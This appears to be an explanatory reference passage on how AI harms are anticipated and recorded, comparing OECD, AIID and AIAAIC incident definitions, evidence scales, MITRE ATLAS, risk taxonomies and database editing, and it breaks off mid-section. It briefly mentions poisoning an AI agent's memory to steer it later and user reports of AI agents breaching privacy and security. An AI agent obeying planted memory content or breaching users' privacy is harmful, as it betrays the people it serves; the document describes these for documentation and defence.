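# How AI harms are anticipated, documented and reclassified

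## When does an AI risk count as a documented harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, screen job applicants, write and run code, and talk with people about their health and troubles, and some have hurt people. Researchers described many of these harms before anyone had seen a case, and much of the public argument about AI still concerns harms that nobody has seen. There are now records of actual cases as well. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection maintained by editors, opened in November 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that gathers events from the news. The European Union and some American states have passed laws that require companies to report the most serious cases.

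People can check warnings about AI risks against recorded cases. Two risks that began as warnings and now have recorded cases are delusions linked to chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as browsers and code) acting beyond their authority. The results of such a check depend on whose records people use, because record-keepers differ in what they count.

### Risk, hazard, harm and near miss

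A risk is a possibility of harm, and its size depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which sets out the OECD's vocabulary, gives the example of a chemical plant. The risk from an explosion is greater when the plant is near many houses, because the explosion would kill more people there even if it were no more likely.

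Harm ordinarily means damage that has already happened to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment. Policy documents use the word less consistently. An annex to the OECD paper uses it for both potential and actual damage, so it helps to check whether "harm" is qualified as "potential" or "actual".

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda include near misses, meaning events that almost caused harm, as well as AI-related risks, to the extent that they could lead to an incident, and elements of a system's design, training or setting. The term therefore covers both an event that has happened, such as a robot arm swinging past a worker's head, and a design flaw that has had no effect so far and may never have one.

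Anyone designing an incident reporting scheme must decide how far a risk has to have developed into harm before it is reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists this "level of risk materialization" as one of seven dimensions of such schemes. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

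### Three definitions of an incident

The OECD keeps the word "incident" for actual harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of certain kinds:

- injury to people or damage to their health, which includes mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
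- harm to property, communities or the environment

Anything short of such harm counts as a "hazard". Experts and government delegates deliberated over the wording for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as any event in which an AI system "is implicated" in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Harm that has not yet occurred or been detected falls into a separate category, the "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this split in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) later adopted it. They borrowed it from computer security, where a known weakness in software and an actual exposure of data are recorded separately. They reasoned that nobody should have to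 wait for the exposure before fixing the weakness.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), also includes potential harm but adds other conditions. Its definition, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, describes an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public", is a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and "causes or potentially causes harm". An event known only inside the company where it happened does not meet this definition, however much damage it did.

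The OECD uses "incident" for AI events that have caused harm, which differs from the word's use in aviation. Aviation databases call events with deaths, injuries or enough damage "accidents" and use "incident" for less serious ones.

### One wrong dose

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. A hospital gives its doctors a chatbot that answers questions about drugs. A doctor asks for the dose of a blood thinner, the chatbot gives ten times the right dose, and the doctor copies it into the order. A nurse preparing the drug thinks the number looks odd, calls the pharmacy and throws the syringe away. A local newspaper reports the incident.

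Another version of this case differs only in that the nurse does not notice and the patient takes the dose. The table gives the likely verdicts and includes two further versions that matter.

| What happens | OECD | AIID | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse happens to notice the error | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) | Incident, if a caught error amounts to a disruption |
| The nurse catches it in a check that the hospital requires for every chatbot dose | Hazard (near miss) | Doubtful; perhaps an issue | The same doubt about disruption |
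| The patient takes the dose and comes to no harm | Hazard | Probably an incident (near harm) | Probably an incident |
| The patient takes the dose and bleeds | Incident | Incident | Incident |

The OECD's definition is the simplest. An event becomes an incident only when somebody is harmed, and swallowing the wrong dose is not in itself harm. The line can still blur because harm to health includes psychological harm. If a patient felt no physical effect but was badly shaken to learn of the error, that might make the event an incident. If the patient died, the event would also be a "serious AI incident", a subset that the OECD modelled on a legal category in the EU's AI Act.

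Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, the AIID accepts a near harm only where an external factor, independent of the system, prevented the outcome. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, it usually is not, because the safeguard worked as designed. A nurse who happens to notice a strange dose from a chatbot is in much the same position as the worker. But the guide defines an AI system broadly, and the definition may include human operators and organisational workflows as well as software. If the hospital requires a nurse to check every chatbot dose before anyone gives the drug, she is arguably part of the system, and her catch is a safeguard working as designed. The guide does not discuss such a case, and two editors could reasonably disagree about it. If two hospitals have equally bad chatbots,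 the one with the formal check may therefore add fewer incidents to the database, even though both catches would be classified the same way under the OECD's categories.

It also matters that the doctor acted on the answer. If the doctor had rejected the figure and looked it up elsewhere, the AIID would usually treat the case as an issue or a product error, because nobody relied on the chatbot.

Both definitions have advantages. If only actual harms count as incidents, the total is at least a count of reported harms. If near harms also count, the collection includes events from which people can learn the same lesson without a patient being injured, since the chatbot's mistake is identical in all four rows of the table. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a near miss and a realised incident among the field's unsolved problems. For now, totals from different collections cannot be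 compared without checking the definitions each one uses.

### Five stages of evidence

These labels classify single events, so they don't measure how much is known about a kind of harm, such as wrong doses from chatbots in general. For that, this reference uses its own scale of five stages that the evidence can reach. No standards body has issued this scale. Each stage has an invented example set in the hospital.

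1. Proposed mechanism: someone explains how the harm could come about. A pharmacist points out that a chatbot can produce a wrong number in the same fluent sentence as a right one, so that a hurried doctor has nothing to warn him.
2. Laboratory demonstration: researchers make it happen under test conditions. They put a thousand dosing questions to the chatbot and find a dozen dangerous answers.
3. Single case: it happens to somebody. A patient bleeds after a ward followed the chatbot's figure.
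4. Repeated cases: it happens again, to other patients, in other hospitals, with other staff.
5. Measured rate: investigators count the harms and divide by the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred.

Dividing by exposure in the last stage makes a large difference. Suppose four patients have come to harm. If doctors relied on the chatbot for 200,000 doses in that time, the harm rate is 2 per 100,000. If they relied on it for 2,000, the rate is 200 per 100,000. A database would show the same four entries either way, which is why Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure. A risk estimate also needs a rate, because it combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. To decide whether the chatbot makes the hospital more dangerous, one would also need the harm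 rate when doctors look doses up in the old way.

Evidence at each stage of the scale bears on a different question, so a later stage is not necessarily better evidence than an earlier one. A mechanism explains how a harm could happen. A laboratory test shows whether it can happen with a given system, a case shows whether it has happened, repetition shows whether it depended on the peculiarities of one ward, and a rate measures how often it happens. A good laboratory test can be stronger evidence of cause than a real case. The researchers know that the wrong number came from the chatbot because they controlled everything else, whereas a patient in the ward may also have had failing kidneys or been taking a second drug that thins the blood. A precise rate can still leave the mechanism unclear.

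Harms also do not have to pass through the stages in order. A patient may bleed before any researcher has thought to test the chatbot, and the explanation may come last. A hospital group with good records could compute a rate without anyone having run a laboratory test. Near misses are hard to place on the scale because the nurse's catch shows the mechanism operating outside the laboratory but is not a case of harm.

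The stages do not match the databases' categories exactly either. In the AIID, a paper that shows a weakness in a type of model is an issue, but a statistical study at the far end of the scale may be one too. Atherton and McGregor classify aggregate research as an issue when it reports a pattern without identifiable events. A careful estimate of the rate at which chatbots injure patients could therefore add nothing to the number of incidents, while a newspaper story about one patient adds an entry.

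### The maturity labels of MITRE ATLAS

Computer security has a published scale that does part of the same work. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. With its data release of September 2025 it added a field called "Technique Maturity", which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The field has three values:

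- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has proved effective in a red team exercise, in which specialists attack a system in order to test its defences, or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a hostile party has used it in a real-world incident.

The same release added a technique for poisoning an AI agent's memory, which means planting material there that will steer the agent later. By these definitions, such a technique would count as feasible if it worked in a university experiment, demonstrated if it succeeded in an exercise against a realistic company assistant, and realized if a criminal used it on a real company. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter in the ATLAS matrix that uses these labels to let defenders separate emerging threats from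 mature ones.

The ATLAS labels are finer than the five stages in the middle and coarser at the ends. They include no label for an attack that someone has only imagined. They divide laboratory evidence in two, which is useful because an attack that works on a bare model in a university may fail against a product with filters and monitoring. "Realized" covers both a single known use and a thousand, and no label shows how often an attack happens.

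Another difference is that ATLAS grades techniques, whereas the five stages grade evidence about harms. An attacker can use a technique and cause a lot of damage or none. ATLAS also covers only attacks, so it excludes the hospital's overdose, which happened because the chatbot was wrong, not because anyone attacked it.

### Why "documented" does not mean "proved"

Suppose the patient did bleed, and her family sues the hospital and the chatbot's maker. The complaint is public, a newspaper reports it, and an AIID editor creates an entry. The harm is now documented, although no court has heard testimony yet.

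According to Atherton and McGregor, the AIID's governing principle is to record "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" without adjudicating every factual claim. The database describes a system as "implicated" if it played an important part in the chain of events. The practical test is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An implicated system need not be the only or main cause, and an entry does not establish that the system had a technical defect or that its developer broke the law.

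Entries differ in how well established the harm is, and their wording is the best guide to this. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when a lawsuit is pending. They state the harm as fact when the company admits it, or when a court or regulator has found a violation. If the parties settle and the defendant admits nothing, the entry keeps its "allegedly". Later reporting can also disprove part of an account, for instance by showing that a figure attributed to a chatbot came from a person. Editors may then reclassify the entry or remove it.

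The OECD's definition does not include the word "alleged" and is stricter about harm, but the entries in the monitor that applies it are not backed by stronger proof. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that these entries come from news articles, whose accuracy and completeness the organisation does not independently verify. An event therefore counts as an incident in the monitor when the press reports that it actually harmed someone.

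The stage the evidence has reached is separate from how well any one case has been proved. A report of a single overdose may rest on a coroner's inquest that had the chatbot's logs in evidence, while twenty entries about another product may rest on complaints that no one has examined.

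## How do researchers identify harms that nobody has yet observed?

An anticipated harm is one that somebody has described but nobody has yet seen. Researchers look for such harms early because a technology is easier to change before it has spread, although its effects are also hardest to know then. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Researchers have several methods, and a company planning a companion chatbot, a program that talks with its user as a friend or partner would, could try all of them.

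### Mechanisms and analogies

Researchers can start from a system's design and ask what it will lead the system to do, who will act on that, and how that person could be harmed. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to predict likely text, which is not always true. "Pigs fly" may appear often in the training text, and "birds can fly" closely resembles "birds cannot fly". A language model should therefore be expected to produce some false statements, and a user who asks about medicine may act on one.

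This method requires knowledge of the system but no users, so researchers can apply it before release. It produces a causal chain, which also suggests where someone could intervene. It doesn't show how often the whole chain will occur. For example, language models can write disinformation, but some researchers predicted that hiring people to write it would remain cheaper, and Weidinger and colleagues left the question open. Closer study of the model would not have settled it, because the answer also depends on wages and on what propagandists want.

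Researchers can also look for an earlier technology that shares the relevant feature, find out how it affected people, and ask whether the differences matter. Industrial robots took over some dangerous and dull tasks in factories and warehouses, but some workers then had to work faster, with less autonomy and less contact with colleagues. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that customer-service staff who work alongside language models could have a similar experience. For a companion chatbot, the obvious comparison is with older chatbots. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study in which people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one.

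Drawing an analogy with an older technology requires good records of that technology, and it tends to miss whatever is new. For example, researchers could not learn how a year of fluent, affectionate conversation affects someone by studying an older chatbot that gave stilted answers about parcels.

### Asking other people

In a literature review, researchers collect the harms that others have described. They set their search terms and inclusion rules, read the papers they find, and record each harm with its source. The resulting list is broad and others can check it, but it has the same gaps as the literature, and readers can mistake a guess repeated in many papers for a finding.

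In a Delphi study, the organisers recruit a panel of experts and question each one separately. They might ask how likely it is that users of the companion chatbot will see less of their friends within two years. They collect the estimates and the reasons, send everyone an anonymous summary, and invite the experts to revise their answers, often over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for one famous professor to sway the rest. The study produces a range of estimates, the reasons for them, and a record of remaining disagreements. However, experts may converge because they are tired or dislike being outliers, and a panel of computer scientists may miss harms that would be obvious to a grief counsellor.

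Scenario writers write a few detailed, consistent stories about how things could go, varying the conditions they are least sure of. In one story the chatbot's maker charges by the minute, and in another it goes bankrupt. A tabletop exercise turns such a story into a meeting where people play roles. For example, players are told that the servers will shut down on Friday, and they have an hour to decide who tells the users and what happens to someone who has talked to the chatbot every night for two years. These exercises are good at finding knock-on effects and tasks that nobody has been assigned, but they need people who know how the organisations involved really behave. They don't yield probabilities, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

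Red-teaming requires a working system. Testers try to make it misbehave and record what happens, so a successful attempt demonstrates the failure in the laboratory. The method suits failures that appear within one session, not harms that develop slowly, such as dependence on an AI companion. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that measures taken before release often miss harms that emerge in particular settings, over long periods, or through unpredictable interactions between people using the tools.

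The remaining method is to consult the people who could be harmed, including people who will never use the product, such as a user's husband. The organisers describe the system in plain terms, ask what could go wrong in their lives, and later show them the draft findings. This can reveal things that the engineers don't know. However, it requires trust, and Rowe and colleagues describe participatory methods as resource-intensive, narrow in scope and slow compared with how quickly companies release AI. People may also find it hard to say what they would do with a technology they have never tried.

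### DeepMind's list of 21 risks

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an influential attempt to combine several of these methods. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, started work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. They gathered possible harms from research on AI ethics and safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, as well as from civil society groups and news reports, and added some from their own experience. They ended up with 21 risks in six areas:

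- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction
- automation, access and environmental harms

The researchers described a mechanism for each area of risk and invented a short exchange with a chatbot to illustrate each risk. They left out harms from training the models, from specific applications, from models that combine language with vision or robotics, and from capabilities they expected to be several years away. The list was therefore meant for the language models of that time and the near future.

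For the 2022 version, DeepMind researchers held workshops to look for emerging risks, then reviewed the literature to fill gaps. They called a risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if there was not but they considered it likely enough to merit attention. They expected more risks to move from "anticipated" to "observed". The 2022 paper still gives the total as 21 risks, but its headings list only 20, ten under each label.

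A risk can count as "observed" in this sense even if nobody was hurt. One observed risk is that bad medical or legal information causes material harm. The evidence includes a test in which a group of medical practitioners asked a chatbot whether an invented patient should kill themselves, and it replied that they should. This test is a laboratory demonstration on the five-stage scale, and a reader who took "observed" to mean a recorded harm would place it at least one stage too high.

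The label could also change without much new evidence. The team marked cheaper disinformation as anticipated in 2021 and as observed in 2022. The evidence in the 2022 paper included a college student's fake blog post, written with the language model GPT-3, and research in which people could not tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by people. The 2021 report had already described the blog post and similar research.

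The risk that people would treat chatbots as human-like and so rely on them too much kept its "anticipated" label in both versions. The 2021 version illustrates it with an invented exchange in which a user who feels anxious and sad asks for help, and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist. Weidinger and colleagues reasoned that fluent language leads users to credit a chatbot with empathy and sound judgement, even when they know that it is a machine. They admitted that there was little research on how people interact with powerful language systems, and they relied mainly on this proposed mechanism and an analogy with earlier chatbots.

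### The first MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were dozens of such lists, and they used the same words for different things. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to combine them in *The AI Risk Repository*. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched seven preprint servers and a large database of academic publications, and asked experts for suggestions. This produced 17,288 unique records. Software that learned from the researchers' decisions ranked the records by likely relevance, and the researchers screened 7,945 of them before meeting their criteria for stopping. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

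The team had named four key papers in advance to check the search, and the software ranked one of them several thousand places too low for anyone to reach it. A different model then ranked it among the first two records. Only 21 of the final 43 documents came from the database search. Another 13 came from following citations and nine from experts, so the database search alone would have missed more than half.

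The researchers copied out 777 risks from the 43 documents and categorized them using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They picked the existing framework that fit best, sorted a sample of risks into it, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories settled. They soon found that they needed two sets of categories, because some authors had classified the causes of danger and others the kinds of damage.

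The causal taxonomy started from a scheme that Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016. That scheme sorts dangerous AI by when the danger arises (before or after deployment) and by whether it comes from outside (on purpose, by mistake or through the environment) or from the system itself. After three rounds of changes, each risk had three labels: the entity that causes it (human or AI), the intent (intentional or unintentional) and the timing (before or after deployment), with "other" available for each. A companion chatbot that accidentally makes its users lonelier would be labelled AI, unintentional and after deployment. This combination was the most common, at 18% of the risks, just ahead of people deliberately misusing a deployed system, at 17%.

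They started the domain taxonomy from DeepMind's six areas, but many risks did not fit, especially failures of the AI systems themselves, attacks on them, and failures of competition and governance. The final taxonomy had seven domains and 23 subdomains, and later versions of the repository are larger. The table gives the share of all extracted risks that fell into each domain and the share of documents that mentioned it.

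| Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 16% | 71% |
| Privacy and security | 14% | 68% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 44% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 14% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | 8% | 41% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 18% | 73% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 24% | 76% |

These percentages measure what authors wrote about, not directly how likely or severe the risks are. Some of the 777 entries overlap because the researchers counted both categories and subcategories, so "privacy risks" and "leaking private data" could each be an entry, and because the 43 documents included three overlapping papers by Weidinger and her colleagues. A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and had to assign a risk that spanned several domains to only one.

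The rules for inclusion matter even more if the aim is to find new harms. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad frameworks, so they excluded documents about a single type of risk, a single sector or a very specific tool, and anything not in English. A paper about one unusual way companion chatbots might affect people would not have qualified. That is reasonable for an overview of the field, but someone who notices a new harm may well describe it first in that kind of paper. Even the broad frameworks that were included mentioned, on average, only 7 of the 23 subdomains, and only 24% mentioned overreliance and unsafe use, the subdomain closest to the companion chatbot example.

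### What authors write when a conference asks them

A general list of harms is not enough, because how serious a harm is depends on how the system is used. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023), by Derczynski and colleagues, points out that false information from a language model is serious when a user asks about politics but minor in creative writing. Somebody therefore has to consider the particular system, and the people who build it know it best. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every submission to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, good and bad.

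For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) put the 1,899 accepted papers in random order and read their statements, stopping after 300, when new ones added little. Nanayakkara sorted passages into themes and discussed the sorting with the other two. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30% of the statements, and some authors praised it without mentioning what it would do for anyone. Bias came up in 24%, though sometimes only in a statistical sense, and privacy in 19%. Effects on the environment appeared in 10%, on work in 6%, and on media, mostly through misinformation, also in 6%.

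Some authors described specific risks that a reader could check. One team, whose algorithm helped plan the work of community health workers, noted that a worker's data-entry error could lead to a wrong recommendation. Another warned that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry and could widen gaps in health. Other authors wrote only that a malicious person might misuse the technology, a risk that applies to nearly any technology.

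Other authors saw no consequences. The conference had told authors that if their paper was theoretical, they could write that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", and some copied this wording exactly. In 9% of the sample, authors stated or implied that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10%, authors also described their work as theoretical but still mentioned possible or indirect effects.

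Limited effort may explain part of this. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite the conference organisers, who found that most submissions had a statement of about 100 words and that about 9% had none. They also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers. The majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and respondents saw it as a burden and wanted examples. The survey is small, and nobody tested whether authors would do better with more time or help. A count of themes also doesn't show whether any of the predictions were right.

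Developers can also describe possible harms in a model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits. Many models on the sharing site Hugging Face have one. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024 and found sections related to risk in 64,116. About 85% of those sections contained no substantive information on risk, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. Only 2,672 cards had risk text that was not copied from another card. The researchers later compared the developers' risks with recorded incidents, but these counts already suggest that including a risk section in a template does little to make developers anticipate harms.

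### Tools that suggest harms

Several groups have built software to help. Rao and colleagues describe five such tools:

- AHA! (2023) presents short stories about possible harms, written by a language model or by crowd workers.
- FarSight (2024) works alongside a developer who is building a prototype. It brings up news articles about related incidents and helps the developer explore possible risks and the people they could affect.
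- ExploreGen (2024) uses a language model to imagine uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels of the EU's AI Act.
- CardGen (2024) fills in missing parts of a model card from papers and software projects.
- RiskRAG (2025) combines ExploreGen with material from other model cards and from the AIID.

For the companion chatbot, AHA! might generate a story about a widower who stops answering his daughter's calls, while FarSight might show the developer a news report about another company's chatbot. Both could help someone who would otherwise write 100 hurried words about possible harms. Tools that retrieve news, incidents and other people's model cards mostly find harms that somebody has already described, so they can inform developers who don't know about those harms but are less suited to finding ones nobody has thought of. Stories and imagined uses can go further, but a plausible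 story is easy to generate and hard to check. Even if developers like the suggestions, that doesn't show the harms will occur. Testing this would require saving a tool's list before a product came out and comparing it with what happened over the following years.

Rowe and colleagues identify harms from users' own descriptions. They took 5.7 million posts from 1,000 communities on the discussion site Reddit, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and had a language model pick out the roughly 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then summarised these posts and grouped them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions, without starting from an existing taxonomy. Concerns that grew over the period included privacy and security breaches by AI agents, and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion.

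Two researchers checked 100 of the filter's decisions, half of them acceptances and half rejections. Only 70% of the accepted posts were about harm from AI, so many of the 575,000 posts it kept may not be, though the team relied on later sorting to remove some of the errors. The filter caught 97% of the relevant posts in this sample, but rejected posts far outnumber accepted ones in the full collection, so even a small error rate among them could mean many missed reports. The team also kept posts about hypothetical harms if the writer expressed anxiety or distress. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A post about grief may mean that the harm has already reached someone, so this method detects harms early more than it anticipates them. Researchers could still learn of a harm this way well before it appears in a court case or a clinical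 study.

### A companion chatbot, from feature to harm

Slattery and colleagues mention in their description of overreliance that it can "weaken social ties". This is a good example of an anticipated harm that is plausible but too vague to test. For an invented companion chatbot, one can spell it out:

1. The feature: the chatbot remembers past conversations and sends the user a friendly message every evening.
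2. The user's behaviour: she answers, and most evenings they talk for an hour.
3. The mechanism: the hour replaces phone calls and visits. The chatbot is never busy or in a bad mood, so arranging to see friends begins to feel like more trouble than it is worth.
4. The affected person: an adult who lives alone and has recently moved to a new city.
5. The harm: six months later she is lonelier than she would have been without the evening messages.

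The last step involves a comparison with what would have happened without the evening messages, so the test needs a control group. Suppose the company switches off the messages for a randomly chosen half of new users who live alone, and after six months both halves fill in a standard loneliness questionnaire. The result would confirm the harm if the users who got the messages were lonelier by at least a margin the researchers had fixed in advance. It would count against the harm if the trial was large enough to detect that margin and found no such difference, or if it found that the messages made people less lonely.

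A survey showing that heavy users of a companion chatbot are lonelier than other people would be much weaker evidence of harm than a trial, since lonely people may be more likely to want a companion. One user's post blaming the chatbot would also be much weaker evidence, although it might justify running the trial.

Each earlier step can fail on its own. If the company's logs show that people ignore the evening messages, the harm cannot come about in this way, though it might in another, for instance if users start the conversations themselves. That result would count against this chain, and anyone who still expected the harm would have to write down a new one.

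### Why some warnings cannot be scored

Suppose researchers had warned only that AI companions could weaken social ties. Five years later, one person finds a man who stopped seeing his friends after he downloaded a companion and declares that the warning came true, while another finds a survey in which most users report no change and declares it a false alarm. Both findings are compatible with the warning, because it left open how many people would be affected, by how much, by when and compared with what. If the two settle these questions only after seeing the evidence, each can choose the answers that suit their case.

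Counting correct predictions would unfairly favor broad warnings over specific ones. Almost any bad experience with an AI companion would count as "psychological harm", while the specific chain of events involving evening messages can easily be wrong.

DeepMind's "anticipated" label has some of the same problems. A risk only had to be likely enough to merit attention, and the list gave no dates or probabilities. This mattered little for guiding work on prevention, since engineers can act on a vague warning. But anyone who now wants to check how accurate the list was has to decide what would count as each risk having occurred, when they already know what happened.

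Finding no cases of a harm is evidence against it only if researchers looked where cases would probably have appeared. The AIID, for example, depends on public reports, and a woman who slowly loses touch with her friends is unlikely to sue anybody or appear in a newspaper. Her absence from the database is therefore only weak evidence that the harm didn't happen. A good warning specifies in advance where the harm would probably show up.

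Finally, the company may read the warning and remove the evening messages. The messages then can't cause the predicted harm, so a warning that worked looks the same as one that was wrong. The forecast should therefore be conditional, such as "If the company releases the chatbot with evening messages, users who live alone will be lonelier after six months." If the company drops the messages, nobody should count the forecast as a miss.

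## How does a report become an entry in an incident database?

A warning can match a database entry only if somebody reported the harm and somebody else turned that report into an entry. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a self-driving bus service in the Japanese city of Toyooka, a bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. The city suspended the service and announced that the six passengers and the crew were unhurt and that the cause was still unknown. Within about a week, the AI Incident Database had listed the crash as Incident 1825.

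### From a city notice to Incident 1825

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID. Under the guide that Atherton and McGregor revised in October 2026, editors first store the source as a report, with its title, author, publication date, web address and full text. They remove advertisements and menus but may not tidy or shorten the story itself, because the report is the evidence. They then write an incident, which is the database's own short account of what happened, or update an existing one.

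Before writing an entry, an editor has to decide whether the source describes an incident. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The bus crash easily meets most of these criteria. The notice doesn't explain why the bus hit the wall, but the editor only needs to judge that the crash probably would not have happened in much the same way without the driving system. The evidence of harm is weakest, since nobody was hurt and the notice mentions no damage, but Atherton and McGregor ordinarily treat any collision involving automated driving as serious enough.

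The editor also searches the database for the same event, using place names, system names and distinctive phrases. A second news story about the wall would become another report under number 1825, as would a lawsuit or the investigators' findings, even if they came out months later. If the same model of bus hit a different wall for similar reasons, that would be a separate event, and editors might record it as a "variant" of the first. An editor who can't tell whether two reports describe the same event should keep the report and ask for a review.

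The new incident needs a title that readers unfamiliar with Toyooka can understand, in this case "Autonomous a2z ROii Bus Struck Roadside Stone Wall During Passenger Trial in Toyooka, Japan". The title omits "allegedly" because the city itself reported the crash. The entry then needs a description of about 500 characters and a date. This crash has a known date, but when editors cannot date an event, they use the date of the first known harm, then that of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source.

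Three fields record the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and whoever suffered or nearly suffered the harm. For the bus, these would be the company that built the driving system, the organisation that ran the trial, and the passengers. The vehicle goes into a fourth field, "implicated systems", along with a general class such as "automated driving systems", so that researchers can find it with similar crashes. The city's notice does not name the manufacturer, so someone presumably identified it from another source. Editors may not guess who was involved. If a lawyer files invented citations and won't say which chatbot produced them, the editor can enter a general class such as "chatbot developers" but may not name OpenAI, even if many lawyers use its chatbot, ChatGPT.

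The AI Incident Database turns the developer, deployer and harmed party fields into a sentence, which can read oddly when one company fills all three. *Incident 30* concerns factory robots that left Tesla 500 cars a week short of its production goal, and its sentence is "Alleged: Tesla developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed Tesla."

### Events that are hard to fit into one entry

Most submissions are less clear-cut than the case of the bus and the wall. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database when it held more than 750 incidents and described the kinds of case that editors found difficult.

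The cause of an incident is often uncertain. Editors work mainly from news stories, lawsuits and other public documents, which rarely describe the system in any detail. The company may have the missing facts, but sometimes nobody does, because the system kept no adequate logs or somebody destroyed them. Even perfect logs would not be enough to establish the cause, because that requires judging what would have happened without the AI system. Editors might learn from the bus's logs why it swerved, but not whether a human driver, meeting the same vehicle on the same road, would also have hit the wall. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect some information to be missing even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

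Dating an incident can be just as difficult. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, if it has, because many children went into foster care. The rules for choosing a date will always produce one, but in a case like this the date depends as much on the rules as on the events.

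Editors also have to decide how many incidents a case contains. They could create one entry for the Dutch scandal or one for every family, and the AIID has a single entry. It also has a single entry for the bus case and for a romance scam in Taiwan (Incident 1824). Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over the scam, which allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). Under the current guide, editors may add a separate entry for one part of a campaign if it has, for example, its own documented victim and date, but they should not create one for every target.

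Some incidents have no identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns a report that YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election. No single viewer was clearly harmed, though society arguably was. Paeth and colleagues explain that the AIID chose to include such cases. The 2026 guide is stricter about statistical patterns, so an editor who received the same report today might well file it as an issue.

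The last difficulty is that the same kind of harm can recur many times. A chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day and gives seriously harmful advice in one of every 100,000 would produce 100 cases a day. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between the beginning of May and the end of July 2026, about as many as this chatbot would produce in a day and a half. To keep such cases manageable, the database can list them as variants under the first similar incident, and it accepts variants without outside reporting. But a variant must involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm, and public reports often don't contain enough detail to check this. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of crashes involving the same car models often lacked any technical detail that would distinguish one crash from another.

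### One arrest, described by cause and by harm

Once an incident is in the database, outside groups can classify it under their own taxonomies. The taxonomy used determines which details of the incident a researcher can search for.

Incident 72 is a good case for comparing two of them. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had written "good morning" on Facebook. Facebook's automatic translation had turned the phrase into "attack them" in Hebrew, according to a *Haaretz* report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The AI Incident Database's *Report 1301* is one of 26 reports attached to the incident.

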